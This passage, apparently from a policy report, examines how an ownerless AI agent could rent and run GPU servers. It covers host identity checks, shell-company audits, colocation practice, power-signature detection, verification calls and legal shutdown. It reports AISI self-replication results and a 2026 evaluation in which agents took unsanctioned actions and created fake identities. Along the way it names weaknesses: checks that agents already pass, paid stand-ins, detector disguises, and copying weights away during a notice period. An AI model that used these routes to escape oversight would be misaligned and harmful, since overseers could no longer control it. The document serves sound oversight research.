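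Spamhaus was trying to stop people who opened accounts in bulk, usually with stolen cards, and expected to lose them within days. Some hosts had told it that half of their new subscriptions were fraudulent. With these customers in mind, it also advised hosts to refuse cryptocurrency, have the cardholder's bank authenticate card payments, and consider requiring foreign customers to pay for at least six months in advance, which a criminal who expects a quick shutdown will not want to do. It suggested passport scans only in extreme cases and warned that some criminals submitted stolen or forged documents.

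Several of these measures deter fraud by making it tedious or expensive. An AI agent that can handle correspondence could maintain a two-way address with little effort. Requiring payment six months ahead would not deter an ownerless machine with money in the bank, because it does not expect to be shut down. Spamhaus also observed that fraudulent customers usually fail to answer e-mails or return calls when a host investigates. A host that relies on silence as a warning sign could miss an agent that replies promptly.

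The joint guidance is still better than what many small hosts probably do, particularly for accounts with no real owner on record. Requiring authenticated proof of identity and a matching bank account would expose many false names, but a genuine company with nobody behind it could supply every item on the list that concerns the company.

### How often firms apply their own rules

Published policies describe what a provider intends to do. A group of political scientists posed as ordinary customers to find out what firms actually do. They wrote to corporate service providers, which set up and sell companies, and asked for shell companies whose owners nobody could trace.

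Findley and colleagues report two rounds of the experiment. In 2010–11 they made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit liability, reduce tax and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what identity documents the provider needed. They randomly varied the consultant's nationality and some of the wording so that some customers looked riskier than others. In 2020–21 they made about 5,400 more approaches, drawing on a larger pool of providers.

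The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the provider required certified photo identification, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it would form the company without any photo identification.

| Outcome, as a share of approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
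| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the earlier round, 22 per cent of the providers that replied asked for no identification, compared with about a quarter in the later one. Refusals also rose, so the industry was not simply becoming laxer. But among the providers willing to do business, the share that asked for no identification rose from roughly 30 per cent to roughly 40. Findley and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because the pool of firms had changed, and say the differences may be too small to support firm conclusions. They are more confident that a decade of new rules had brought no visible improvement.

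The researchers ended each exchange once the provider had stated its requirements, so a firm could have become stricter later. Allred and colleagues report some reassuring evidence from an earlier study, in which one of the researchers followed 45 firms to the final step and none changed its demands.

Riskier customers met only slightly more resistance. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, Zimmerman's summary of the first round, gives figures for providers outside the United States. An ordinary customer from a wealthy, low-corruption country received an offer that required no identification in 8.7 per cent of approaches, compared with 8.9 per cent for a customer from a highly corrupt country who worked in government procurement. Only a profile that suggested terrorist financing lowered the rate much, to 5.4 per cent, and many providers approached with that profile did not reply.

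A customer had to approach more than 25 providers in offshore centres to find one that would sell an untraceable company, but only about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. In the United States, most providers never replied, but 274 of the 660 that did asked for no identification. Allred and colleagues found that a country's official FATF grade for company transparency explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in how its company providers behaved. A host that decides how closely to check customers by billing country, and relaxes its checks for rich countries, may therefore be relaxing them where anonymous companies have been easiest to buy.

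These experiments are relevant to hosting because a company can go on to rent a server whether or not its seller checked the buyer. A host that accepts a register entry as proof of identity relies on the firm that formed the company. If that firm made no checks, the host's check confirms only that the company exists.

Hosts also rely on banks. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies with different levels of apparent risk and asked banks around the world for corporate accounts. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), they contacted 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms. Banks were about as likely to reply, offer an account or identify the owner when the company was high-risk as when it was low-risk. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. The researchers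 suggest that banks follow habits and standard procedures without weighing each customer.

Given that result, a host should not assume that a bank looked harder at an odd company than at an ordinary one. Many banks may apply the same identity check to everyone, and that check may well include a passport. The one-cent payment proves that an account exists and that some bank was satisfied, probably by the kind of documents the host would have asked for itself.

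No equivalent experiment on bare-metal or colocation providers appears to have been published, and hosts might check customers either less or more than company-formation firms do. Hosts generally have weaker legal duties, which suggests that they would ask for less. But unlike company-formation firms, they have commercial reasons to check, because they lose money to customers who pay with stolen cards and have to deal with complaints about abusive ones. Those reasons would not lead a host to look for an ownerless machine that pays its bills.

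A regulator or university could run the missing experiment with a similar design. It would send hosts matched orders for an eight-GPU server under profiles that differ only in risk, record what each host asks for, and cancel before delivery. The experiment would have to measure more than the average, because a refused customer can apply elsewhere. If one host in ten asked for no identification, and hosts decided independently, a customer who approached 22 hosts would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that didn't ask. Spamhaus advises each host to keep a blocklist of customers who have broken its rules. A list shared between hosts would do more against repeated applications, but the data-protection limits that Spamhaus mentions would probably restrict it more.

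### AI systems and identity checks

In the experiments, people wrote to firms, and an AI system might do better or worse. The most relevant evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI's self-replication evaluations test the separate skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other machines. According to the report, success rates on them rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists passing identity checks among the tasks on which AISI saw growing success.

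AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the best models were strongest at the early stages of self-replication, which include obtaining money and computing power. A host's sign-up procedure is supposed to guard these early stages. The models struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep their access.

AISI cautions that the skills improved only in controlled, simplified environments, and that a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world or would try to without instruction. It had found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. The 60 per cent is a rate across many tasks, so it does not measure a model's chance of getting past a host. A simplified identity check in a test environment may have little in common with one in which a contractor examines a passport and matches it to a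 live face.

In 2026, a routine cyber evaluation accidentally produced evidence from the open internet. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during the evaluation. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026) adds that one agent created fake online identities to gain unauthorised access to secure systems. The episode with the open-source maintainer appears to be part of the same incident.

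The caution about simplified environments applies less to these agents because they dealt with real people. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. But none of the published accounts describes an agent presenting a government document to a hosting provider or completing a live camera check.

Better AI systems threaten some sign-up checks more than others. E-mail codes, web forms and written answers to a salesperson test whether the customer can produce suitable text, which AI agents already do well. A camera check against a genuine identity document still requires a person's face. That check is more likely to fail because a real person is paid to complete it and then has nothing more to do with the machine.

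## Receiving, installing and repairing the hardware

After signing a contract, a colocation customer has to get the server into the building. An eight-GPU server weighs more than 100 kg, and someone has to lift it into a rack and connect it to power and a network line. The customer can pay the facility's technicians to do nearly all of this work, though colocation staff seem more likely to meet whoever is behind a machine at this stage than at any other.

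### From the loading dock to the first login

Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX* describes the delivery process for the company's data centres, which Equinix calls IBXs. At least 24 hours before a delivery, the customer opens an order in an online portal and enters the carrier, tracking number, arrival date, company name, size and weight of the boxes, and destination cage, a fenced area that holds one customer's racks. The required details do not include serial numbers or proof of purchase. Anyone with shipping permission on the customer's account can place the order.

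An AI server needs such an order because Equinix rejects unannounced shipments heavier than 27 kg. Equinix also refuses deliveries for companies that have no space in the building or whose service has not started. Other operators can be less strict. 365 Data Centers' *Shipping and Receiving Policy* (2023) requires customers to give notice at the Boca and Buffalo sites but not at Bridgewater, and treats notice in Chicago as only a courtesy.

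Equinix stores a shipment for five business days. If nobody collects it, the company sends reminders. After ten days, even if the customer hasn't replied, its staff unpack the equipment, move it to the customer's cage if it fits, and charge a fee.

Customers of Rackspace, a hosting company, unpack and install their own equipment unless their contract includes paid installation. Equinix sells installation as an addition to the shipment order, and Gcore's *Smart Hands* covers full installations with no customer team on site. Some facilities expect the customer to be present when they connect the power. According to *Colocation Onboarding* from Voonami, a Utah provider, its staff arrange a time to meet the customer and plug in the equipment.

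Once the server has power and a network cable, the customer can do the rest of the setup remotely. AI servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that works even when the main one is off. Cisco tells owners of one of its AI servers to sign in to the BMC, update the machine's built-in software and install the operating system over the network. NVIDIA's *First Boot Setup* explains that owners of a B200 server can also use the BMC to switch the server on for the first time, before they create the administrator account.

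| Step | Who acts | Usual record | Must the customer appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment notice | Anyone with permission on the account | Carrier, date, company, weight, cage | No |
| Loading dock | Carrier and dock staff | Arrival, number of packages, visible damage | No |
| Storage | Dock staff | Date of arrival and of removal | No |
| Mounting | Customer or technicians | Work order and time billed, if technicians do it | Only without paid installation |
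| Power | Technicians, sometimes with the customer | Circuit and reserved power | At some facilities |
| Network connection | Technicians | Port, cable and network address | No |
| First login | Customer, through the BMC | Usually nothing at the facility | No |

### Access control

A customer who does visit goes through a thorough identity check. Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX* requires a government photo ID that matches the name on the visitor list, and a personal QR code that security staff scan. On their first visit, regular contacts also register a biometric scan, have their photograph taken and receive an access card. Guests must stay with a registered visitor, according to Equinix's *Visiting an IBX*. At the US operator Bluebird, customers give each visitor's name and employer in advance, and visitors hand over photo ID at the guard station (Bluebird, 2023).

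These checks protect the equipment from intruders. The guard compares the visitor with a list supplied by the customer, which confirms who the visitor is but not whether they have any authority over the server. Customers who never visit are not checked.

The University of Colorado's *Data Center Colocation* rules are stricter. They give access only to named individuals, who each set a PIN during a compulsory tour, and they require customers to consult the data-centre team before installing new equipment. Every customer there belongs to the university, however, so attending in person is little trouble for them.

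### Remote hands

The data-centre company STACK (2025) offers to mount and cable equipment, replace parts, audit inventory and take photographs. It describes its basic services as work done in the customer's absence. Its staff will also escort outside technicians, so the customer need not be present when the manufacturer sends someone to make a repair.

Other providers do much the same work at very different prices. Iron Mountain's *Smart Hands spec sheet* lists a lower rate for customers on a monthly retainer. Tier.Net's *Remote Hands Rates* lists mounting, power cycling and simple drive swaps as free. 365 Data Centers' *Remote Hands Policy* (2022) requires detailed written instructions before technicians mount anything. *Requesting Remote Hands* is from Fyra Stack, a small host that invites customers to ship their servers in.

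| Provider | Published scope | Hourly price |
|---|---|---|
| STACK | Mounting, cabling, parts, audits, escorts | $250; $375 outside business hours |
| Iron Mountain | Mounting, reboots, parts, inventory | About $100 on retainer; $200 otherwise |
| Rackspace | Mounting, cabling, parts, visual checks | $185 |
| Tier.Net | Work beyond its free services | $125; $160 to $250 after hours |
| 365 Data Centers | Mounting, audits | $125 on a 20-hour annual plan |
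| Fyra Stack | Power cycling, drives, cables | $50 |

Rackspace also publishes the time it expects each task to take, which gives a rough price for installing one DGX H100:

- Mounting the server takes 60 minutes.
- Connecting its six power cords takes 60 minutes.
- Connecting three network cables takes 60 minutes.
- Switching it on and checking the lights takes 30 minutes.

The total is three and a half hours, or $648. A server this heavy could need a second technician, which would raise the bill. Stanford University's data centre charges a flat $682 to install a server, and phoenixNAP's *Colocation Pricing* puts deployment by the provider at $500 to $3,000. All of these fees are less than the $4,120 a month it costs to house and power one H100 server, so customers would rarely go to the site just to save money on installation.

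Customers usually order the work online. According to Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs*, anyone with the right permission on the account can place an order. Equinix may ask for more detailed written instructions and may reject unreasonable requests. An AI agent with the account's login could probably make reasonable requests and write the instructions.

### Bare-metal hosting

A bare-metal customer arranges no delivery and receives only login details, because the host has already mounted the machine. The host knows its machines' serial numbers and has no reason to let the customer into the building.

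Repairs need little contact either, because a host with spare machines can move the customer to another one. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), IBM's account of its Vela computing system, describes keeping about 10 per cent of servers as a buffer and restarting work automatically after a crash. Bare-metal customers may have to reinstall their software after a swap, but a short exchange of support messages would be enough to arrange that. A call to the customer is the only check considered below that a host could use.

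### How often a server needs a technician

Colocation customers have to arrange each repair themselves. Most published failure rates measure interruptions to large training jobs, and many of those interruptions don't need a technician on site.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job, or 0.84 per server per year. Of these, 78 per cent were hardware-related, or 0.65 per server per year. At that rate, a group of 20 servers would have about 13 hardware-related interruptions a year.

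This probably overestimates visits. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites two production studies where restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent and 73 per cent of failures respectively. Other faults need a full reboot, which the owner can order through the BMC. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors in a GPU's built-in control processor required a full reboot, although staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory.

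*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) gives a lower estimate. It covers 63 eight-GPU B200 servers over 55 days and reports 13 GPU hardware failures. Ten of these produced error codes for which the recommended remedy was a restart or a reset. The paper describes only one GPU that had to be replaced, after the server stopped recognising it. That works out at 0.11 replacements per server a year, though there may have been others that the paper doesn't mention.

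IBM's figures are the closest to a count of physical repairs. About 2 per cent of its servers, which used the older A100 chip, crashed each month, and 5 per cent in the worst case. Most of these crashes came from failed GPU boards or failed links between GPUs, and the vendor usually had to fix or replace the system.

| Basis of the estimate | One server, per year | 20 servers, per year |
|---|---|---|
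| Lablup, GPU replaced | 0.11 | 2 |
| IBM, average month | 0.24 | 5 |
| IBM, worst month all year | 0.60 | 12 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, all hardware-related interruptions | 0.65 | 13 |
| Lablup, all GPU hardware failures | 1.37 | 27 |

A reasonable central estimate is therefore one technician visit every four years for a single server and five a year for a group of 20. If failures were independent, a single server would have a 79 per cent chance of going a year without a visit, and the group would have less than a 1 per cent chance. But failures cluster on particular servers (one of Lablup's had three of the ten failures with error codes), so a typical server needs a technician less often than the average.

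An owner can also postpone some repairs. If one of eight H100s failed, the other seven would together still have 560 GB of memory, enough for the 525 GB of 4-bit weights in the trillion-parameter example. The model might keep running after some reconfiguration, but very little memory would be left for conversations.

The manufacturer is often involved when a GPU needs replacing. Lenovo's *Rear H100/H200 GPU replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the work on its servers to technicians certified by Lenovo. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard* requires two people and a lifting device to remove the board that carries eight B200s. Owners of a DGX H100 have to get a return number from NVIDIA's support service and use only parts that NVIDIA supplies. Unless the owner uses an independent repairer, the manufacturer therefore has its own record of who asked for the repair, which an investigator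 could compare with the facility's.

### What a technician could reasonably notice

A technician who mounts an eight-GPU server can see what it is, read its serial number and compare the name on the shipping label with the name on the account. During a repair, the technician can see which part has failed and whether the rest of the equipment matches the customer's description. None of this shows who controls the machine, and a screen connected to it will probably show only a login prompt.

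The customer's behaviour is more informative. Staff might notice that nobody has ever visited or telephoned, or that the named contact cannot explain a request. But facilities that work around the clock divide jobs among shifts, so a technician may see only one request. Rackspace is better placed than most to notice, because it assigns each new customer an implementation leader, who arranges the move-in date and trains the customer to use its portal. The leader could notice that no person took part in the training. Staff would still need a reason to report it, since many legitimate customers also manage their servers remotely.

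### What a facility could require

A facility could refuse to connect an AI server until a verified person has come to the site. Many facilities already have the identity checks and access cards this would require. The visitor would also have to explain what the server is for and who can switch it off, because even a courier could pass an identity check. If a server had no owner and nobody to represent it, it would not be connected. A paid stand-in might get it connected, but the facility could then give an investigator that person's photograph and verified name.

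This is the most expensive requirement for customers who never visit. A trip that costs, for illustration, $1,500 in travel and working time would more than triple the $648 installation bill. Fyra Stack rents space for a small server from $50 a month, so the same trip would cost as much as two and a half years' rent. A facility could limit the rule to customers who ask for about 10 kW in one rack, which would spare most customers the trip. It could also accept a live video call with an identity check, which would take perhaps half an hour but provide weaker evidence than a visit.

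Recording serial numbers against proof of purchase would be cheaper. Expedient's *Equipment Removal, Shipping, Receiving and Storage Policy* (2014, updated 2025) already lets staff record visible serial numbers on arriving equipment worth more than $1,000, and requires them to verify the numbers when equipment leaves. Aquatis, a small host, includes an inventory audit in its colocation service. At Rackspace's rate, fifteen minutes of a technician's time per server costs $46, or $925 for 20 servers. Customers would also have to find their invoices, which could be difficult for those who lease equipment or buy it second-hand.

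The check could expose stolen hardware and would let an investigator trace a machine to its seller. It would do little against a registered shell company, because the company can have a genuine invoice.

Before starting physical work, the technician could call a named person, on a number the facility had verified independently, to confirm the job and check that the customer still has someone there. If each call took 15 minutes, the calls for installation and an average year's repairs would add about $57 to the first-year bill for one server and $270 for a group of 20. The delay would be a bigger problem, because a customer whose server failed at night would have to wake someone or wait until morning. A facility would therefore probably exempt simple reboots.

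AI systems can hold a telephone conversation, so a voice alone is weak evidence that the caller is a person. A video call would be better if the facility could compare the face with a photograph taken at installation. Calls about repairs would also be too infrequent to serve as a check on a customer with a single server, which may go years without a repair.

Equinix already cancels a person's physical access if they have not checked in at any of its sites for 365 days, but leaves their portal account active. A facility could use its check-in records to find AI servers whose owners nobody has met for a year, and arrange a short video call with each owner. Most would be ordinary customers who work remotely. The call would take them half an hour a year, far less time than a compulsory visit would.

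## Finding and shutting off a machine nobody answers for

A customer with one colocated AI server may go years without visiting it or ordering a repair. The provider still collects information throughout the contract, mainly for billing and maintenance. To find an ownerless machine, the provider would have to use those records or contact the customer. It would then need a lawful way to shut the machine off.

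### What a provider sees during a contract

The operator of a colocation facility measures how much power each customer draws and, if it supplies the network line, how much data passes through it. It also knows whether the customer pays, visits and replies to messages, and it receives complaints when a customer's machine sends spam or attacks other computers. A bare-metal host has similar records, except for visits, because its customers never come in person. Neither can normally see the software or data on the machine.

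*Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on six interviews with commercial computing providers, rates the records a provider holds on its customers by how easily a customer could falsify them. Customers can fake much of their personal information, but they can hardly alter the billing record of what hardware they used and for how long. Power and network readings fall in between, because customers can disguise their work, though doing so would probably reduce performance.

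The interviews were about providers that own the machines. Some of these providers can see how busy each accelerator is, but a colocation facility has no monitoring software on a customer's server. Unless its staff recorded the server's model when it arrived, the facility may know only that one rack draws 10 kW.

The next table shows what a facility would probably see from three customers who all pay on time. The entries are expectations, since nobody has measured a confirmed ownerless machine.

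| Record | Forgotten server doing nothing | Ownerless AI server at work | Small AI company with remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Low and flat | High, varying with demand | High, varying with demand |
| Traffic | Almost none | Modest | Modest |
| Complaints | Rare, unless an intruder takes over the machine | None, if it harms nobody | Rare |
| Visits | None | None | Few or none |
| Replies to messages | Often none | Possibly prompt | Usually prompt |
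| Live call with a verified person | Someone at the company can take it | Nobody can, except a stand-in | The named person can take it |

The ownerless server and the small company differ clearly only in the last row. Traffic volume would not help much in telling them apart. If a server produced 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it would send about 20 kilobytes of text a second. Formatting and encryption multiply that figure, but the total is still tiny for a data-centre connection.

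### What power readings reveal

Power readings can show whether a server is busy or idle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) puts idle draw at 20 to 25 per cent of full power, which would be 2 to 2.6 kW for a DGX H100. Training keeps accelerators near full power for days or months, while the power drawn by inference (running a finished model) varies irregularly with users' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaks left about 3 per cent of the power supply unused, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

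Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a classifier that used readings from inside the servers to distinguish ten designs of AI workload with 95 per cent accuracy. It would probably be less accurate with real customers, because researchers in this field mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

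More recent work needs no access to the servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses only readings from a power meter at the edge of a facility. In a large training run, the accelerators calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. This produces a regular ripple in the facility's total power draw. The ripple's frequency drifts when, for example, one slow accelerator holds up the rest, so the detector tracks the changing frequency instead of looking for a fixed one.

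In simulations, the detector identified at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. A billing meter that records a total every fifteen minutes would be far too slow. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising training. Only one hid a large share of runs from the detector, and in small-scale tests that method raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

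The detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of five-minute observations. At that rate, a facility that trained nothing would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine observations over a longer period, which cut false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days. They have not yet tried this combined test on a real facility, and they built their own model of inference without checking it against measured power.

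The larger problem in finding an ownerless machine is that the detector treats inference as normal background, so it would ignore the work of an agent that earned money by answering users' questions. Training would also be harder to detect on a single server than on a cluster. On one accelerator, the training ripple was only about 0.4 per cent of the power draw, because there were no other accelerators to exchange results with.

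Kimpson and colleagues describe two other methods from 2026 that measure closer to the chip. A probe clamped around an accelerator's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, and readings from the chip's own sensors identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The sensor method's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads when someone disguised them. A colocation facility would need the customer's cooperation to use either method. All three methods help show what a machine is doing, which would matter for a rule about large training runs, but a training run with nobody in charge produces the same ripple as any other.

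### Servers that ran unnoticed for months

Companies often lose track of servers even while they have staff to look after them. In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) measured how often this happens, using data from TSO Logic, which sells software for finding underused machines. They counted a server as comatose if it showed no network, user, connection, memory or processor activity for six months or more.

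In 2014, about 30 per cent of roughly 4,000 servers at five sites were comatose. Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week* describes the next year's sample, which had more than 16,000 physical servers. At the seven sites new to the study, 23 per cent were comatose. Koomey and Taylor combined these with the 2014 results and estimated that 25 per cent of servers were comatose at companies that had done nothing about the problem. About 30 per cent of virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one) were also comatose.

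These figures are rough. The sites were all TSO Logic's customers, and the data are more than a decade old. The description of the method also gives the observation period as six months but counts 5,760 fifteen-minute intervals, which add up to only 60 days. If the shorter period is right, some of the servers may have been silent for two months instead of six. Even two months is long enough to show that a machine can keep using power without anyone asking why.

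After managers at four of the original sites saw the measurements, their companies cut the share of comatose servers there from 34 per cent to 8 per cent in a year. Koomey told CIO, in *1 in 3 data center servers is a zombie*, that the problem was more about management than technology.

Unlike these machines, an ownerless AI server would be busy, so software that searches for inactivity would miss it. It would also be expensive. One H100 server costs about $4,120 a month to house and power, enough for an accountant at a functioning company to question the bill. If the company has no staff left, nobody would read the bill or a report on its servers.

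A facility could still use the method that worked at the four sites. It could hold a yearly video call with AI customers who never visit, and send them a statement of their machines and power use beforehand. An ordinary customer might find a forgotten server this way.

### The false-alarm problem

Ownerless machines are probably rare, which makes them hard to find even with a fairly accurate check. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom five have ownerless machines. It runs a check that catches 80 per cent of ownerless machines and wrongly flags 2 per cent of ordinary customers. The check might flag customers who have not visited or telephoned for a year and whose companies are late with their official filings.

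- The check flags 4 of the 5 ownerless machines.
- It also flags about 200 of the 9,995 ordinary customers.
- Only 4 of the 204 flagged customers, or 2 per cent, have an ownerless machine.

If the provider disconnected everyone on the list, it would take 200 legitimate customers offline and stop only four of the five machines.

A second check can shorten the list before anyone loses service. The provider could ask each flagged customer for a live video call with a person whose identity it has verified. Suppose that 5 per cent of ordinary customers miss the deadline for the call because they are ill, on holiday or badly organised, and that 90 per cent of ownerless machines fail the check, while the rest pass because a paid stand-in takes the call. About 10 ordinary customers and, on average, 3.6 ownerless machines would remain on the list, so about one in four of the remaining cases would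 be ownerless.

The result depends on how people behave on the second check, as the variations below show.

| Procedure | Calls | Ownerless machines still flagged | Ordinary customers still flagged | Share that are ownerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 0 | 4 | 200 | 2% |
| First check, then a call | 204 | 3.6 | 10 | 26% |
| The same, but 20% of flagged ordinary customers miss the call | 204 | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |
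| The same as the second row, but stand-ins take half of the calls for ownerless machines | 204 | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| A call to every customer, with no first check | 10,000 | 4.5 | 500 | 1% |

The third row is more realistic than the second because customers who ignore messages are more likely than others to be on the list and to miss a call. A provider could reach more of them by offering a second appointment and trying a different contact at the company.

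At half an hour each, 204 calls take 102 hours, which is manageable for a provider with 10,000 customers. Calling everyone would take 5,000 hours and leave far more ordinary customers flagged. The provider could also check only customers with AI servers. If there were 1,000 of these, including all five with ownerless machines, the first check would flag about 20 ordinary customers instead of 200.

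For the 12 to 44 cases that remain after a first check and a call, staff could look up each company's register entry, call its directors on numbers found independently, and write to its registered address. The provider should suspend service only if these attempts fail, unless the machine is causing harm.

All of these rates are assumptions. A provider could measure its rate of false alarms by trying the check on its own customers and following up on each flag. To measure the share of ownerless machines the check catches, it would need known cases, which it could create by hiring testers to pose as customers, rent machines and then stop taking calls. It should also count false alarms over a whole year. If a monthly check flagged 200 new customers each time, it would produce 2,400 cases a year.

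### From complaint to seizure

Most action against a hosted machine begins with a complaint and goes no further than the provider. Courts and police become involved when the provider refuses to act, the case is serious, or investigators want the machine as evidence. The steps below are typical, but contracts and national laws differ, and an urgent case may skip several steps.

| Step | Who can start or order it | Machine the host owns | Machine the customer owns |
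|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Anyone affected, or a public agency | The host usually forwards it to the customer | The facility usually forwards it to the customer |
| Notice | The provider, under its contract | The customer has a deadline to reply or fix the problem | The same |
| Suspension | The provider under its contract, or a court | The host locks the customer's account and may block logins | The facility stops visits and remote hands, but the machine can keep running |
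| Disconnection | The provider, the network company that supplies the line, or a court | The host turns off the network port | The facility unplugs the network cables |
| Power cut | The provider under its contract, or a court | The host switches off its own server | The facility switches off the circuit |
| Search warrant | A judge, usually at the request of police or prosecutors | Officers may search the machine and copy its data | The same |
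| Seizure | Police, under a warrant or similar order | Officers remove the host's property | Officers remove the customer's property |

*Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off a customer's whole account as highly feasible and common, because the provider controls the hardware both physically and through its management software. The provider cannot currently stop only a particular AI model without seeing the customer's code or data. If a company ran its accounting software on the same server as an abandoned agent, the provider would therefore have to shut off both.

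Colocation customers sometimes buy their connection from a separate network company. The facility can still disconnect them by unplugging the cable to that company's equipment. It also has to unplug the cable to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), because otherwise someone could use the controller to erase the disks after the main connection is cut.

Cutting the power immediately could destroy evidence, because a server loses everything in its working memory when it switches off, including the keys that unlock encrypted disks. Investigators who want to know who set up the machine would usually prefer it disconnected from the network but still running until a specialist has copied the memory.

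Notice protects ordinary customers from mistakes, but it gives a rogue agent time to copy itself elsewhere. The 1.05 TB of weights in the trillion-parameter example would take a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the provider limited the line to 10 megabits per second during the notice period, the transfer would take almost ten days, while text answers to users could probably continue. The limit would do little against an agent built on an openly available model, which could download the weights again at its new location and would need to send only its own records and passwords.

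The provider also needs contractual grounds to shut off the machine. If the contract allows suspension only for unpaid bills or abuse, the provider has no clear right to suspend a customer who pays and harms nobody. The provider could require each customer to keep a verified person available to reply by a fixed deadline, and reserve the right to suspend service if nobody does.

### When the customer owns the hardware

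A bare-metal host that ends a contract can take back the server, erase it and rent it to someone else. The customer's rights mostly concern its data and any rent already paid. The host should still wait before erasing anything, since the customer may dispute the decision and investigators may want the disks.

A colocation facility controls the building, the electricity and perhaps the network line, but someone else owns the machine. The facility can stop supplying services if the contract allows this. It generally has no right to log in, copy the disks or use the machine, and breaking into the server could be a crime even inside the facility's own building. Some contracts let the facility keep or sell equipment to recover unpaid rent, but this doesn't apply if the customer has paid in full.

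The facility may not know who owns an apparently abandoned server. The customer could have leased it or used it as collateral for a bank loan. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing automatically bars most creditors from taking the bankrupt company's property without the court's permission. In England and Wales, the property of a dissolved company normally passes to the Crown. A facility that sold the machine too soon could owe money to any of these parties.

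A facility could therefore disconnect a colocated server in minutes, but lawfully removing it could take months. The delay does not matter much for safety, because a server without a network connection cannot answer users, receive money or contact other machines. Meanwhile, however, the facility cannot rent the rack to anyone else, which gives it a reason to include rules on abandoned equipment in the contract.

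### The Dallas raids of 2009

In March and April 2009, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) raided two small colocation businesses in Dallas while investigating complaints from the telephone companies AT&T and Verizon about unpaid bills. In the first raid, on 12 March, agents took about 220 servers from Crydon, along with routers, storage cabinets and power strips, according to Zetter's *FBI Defends Disruptive Raids on Texas Data Centers* (2009). Crydon's owner said more than 300 customers had equipment there, Data Center Knowledge reported.

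The second raid, on 2 April, was at Core IP Networks, which rented space from another provider, Telx, in a building owned by Digital Realty. Miller (2009) reported in *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* that agents appeared to have taken every server in Core IP's space, which housed equipment for about 50 businesses. Some were telephone companies, and the raid reportedly disrupted the system that tells emergency services where a caller is. Core IP's chief executive, Matthew Simpson, said agents threatened to arrest customers who came to collect their equipment. The FBI expected the affected companies to wait several days for their servers, but said they could speed up the process by contacting the agency.

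One of those companies, Liquid Motors, managed stock lists for car dealers and was not a suspect. It had duplicate servers and backup tapes, but the FBI took them all. Zetter (2009), in *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI*, reports that Liquid Motors asked a federal court to order their return. The judge refused after speaking, without the company present, with the agent who had led the raid. The agent said that the FBI was investigating the facility's owner, and that other people might have used Liquid Motors' equipment to commit fraud.

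The warrant papers for the FBI's raid on Core IP named a single cabinet as the target, according to Forensic Focus' *When the FBI Raids a Data Center*, but that cabinet also served dozens of other businesses. Customer records could normally help agents separate one customer's equipment from another's, but the suspects ran the facility, so the FBI had reason to distrust its records.

The suspicion was well founded. In December 2011 a jury convicted Simpson of conspiracy, destroying evidence and other offences (U.S. Department of Justice, *Defendants Convicted in Massive Cybercrime Conspiracy*, 2011). Twelve other defendants, including Crydon's owner, pleaded guilty. Prosecutors put the total fraud at more than $20 million. A federal appeals court reversed only Simpson's conviction for registering a false domain name (Graves, 2014). The same court later upheld two consecutive 20-year sentences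 in *United States v. Simpson* (Owen, 2015). The convictions justify the investigation, but they do not show that the FBI needed to take every customer's servers.

The group's methods are directly relevant to customer checks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its members hid behind shell companies and paid people, some of them homeless, to pose as directors and managers. They used these companies to obtain computers, racks, generators and office space, deceiving landlords, power companies and credit-reporting agencies, among others. An AI agent would not have to invent this method, because criminals have already used it to equip data centres.

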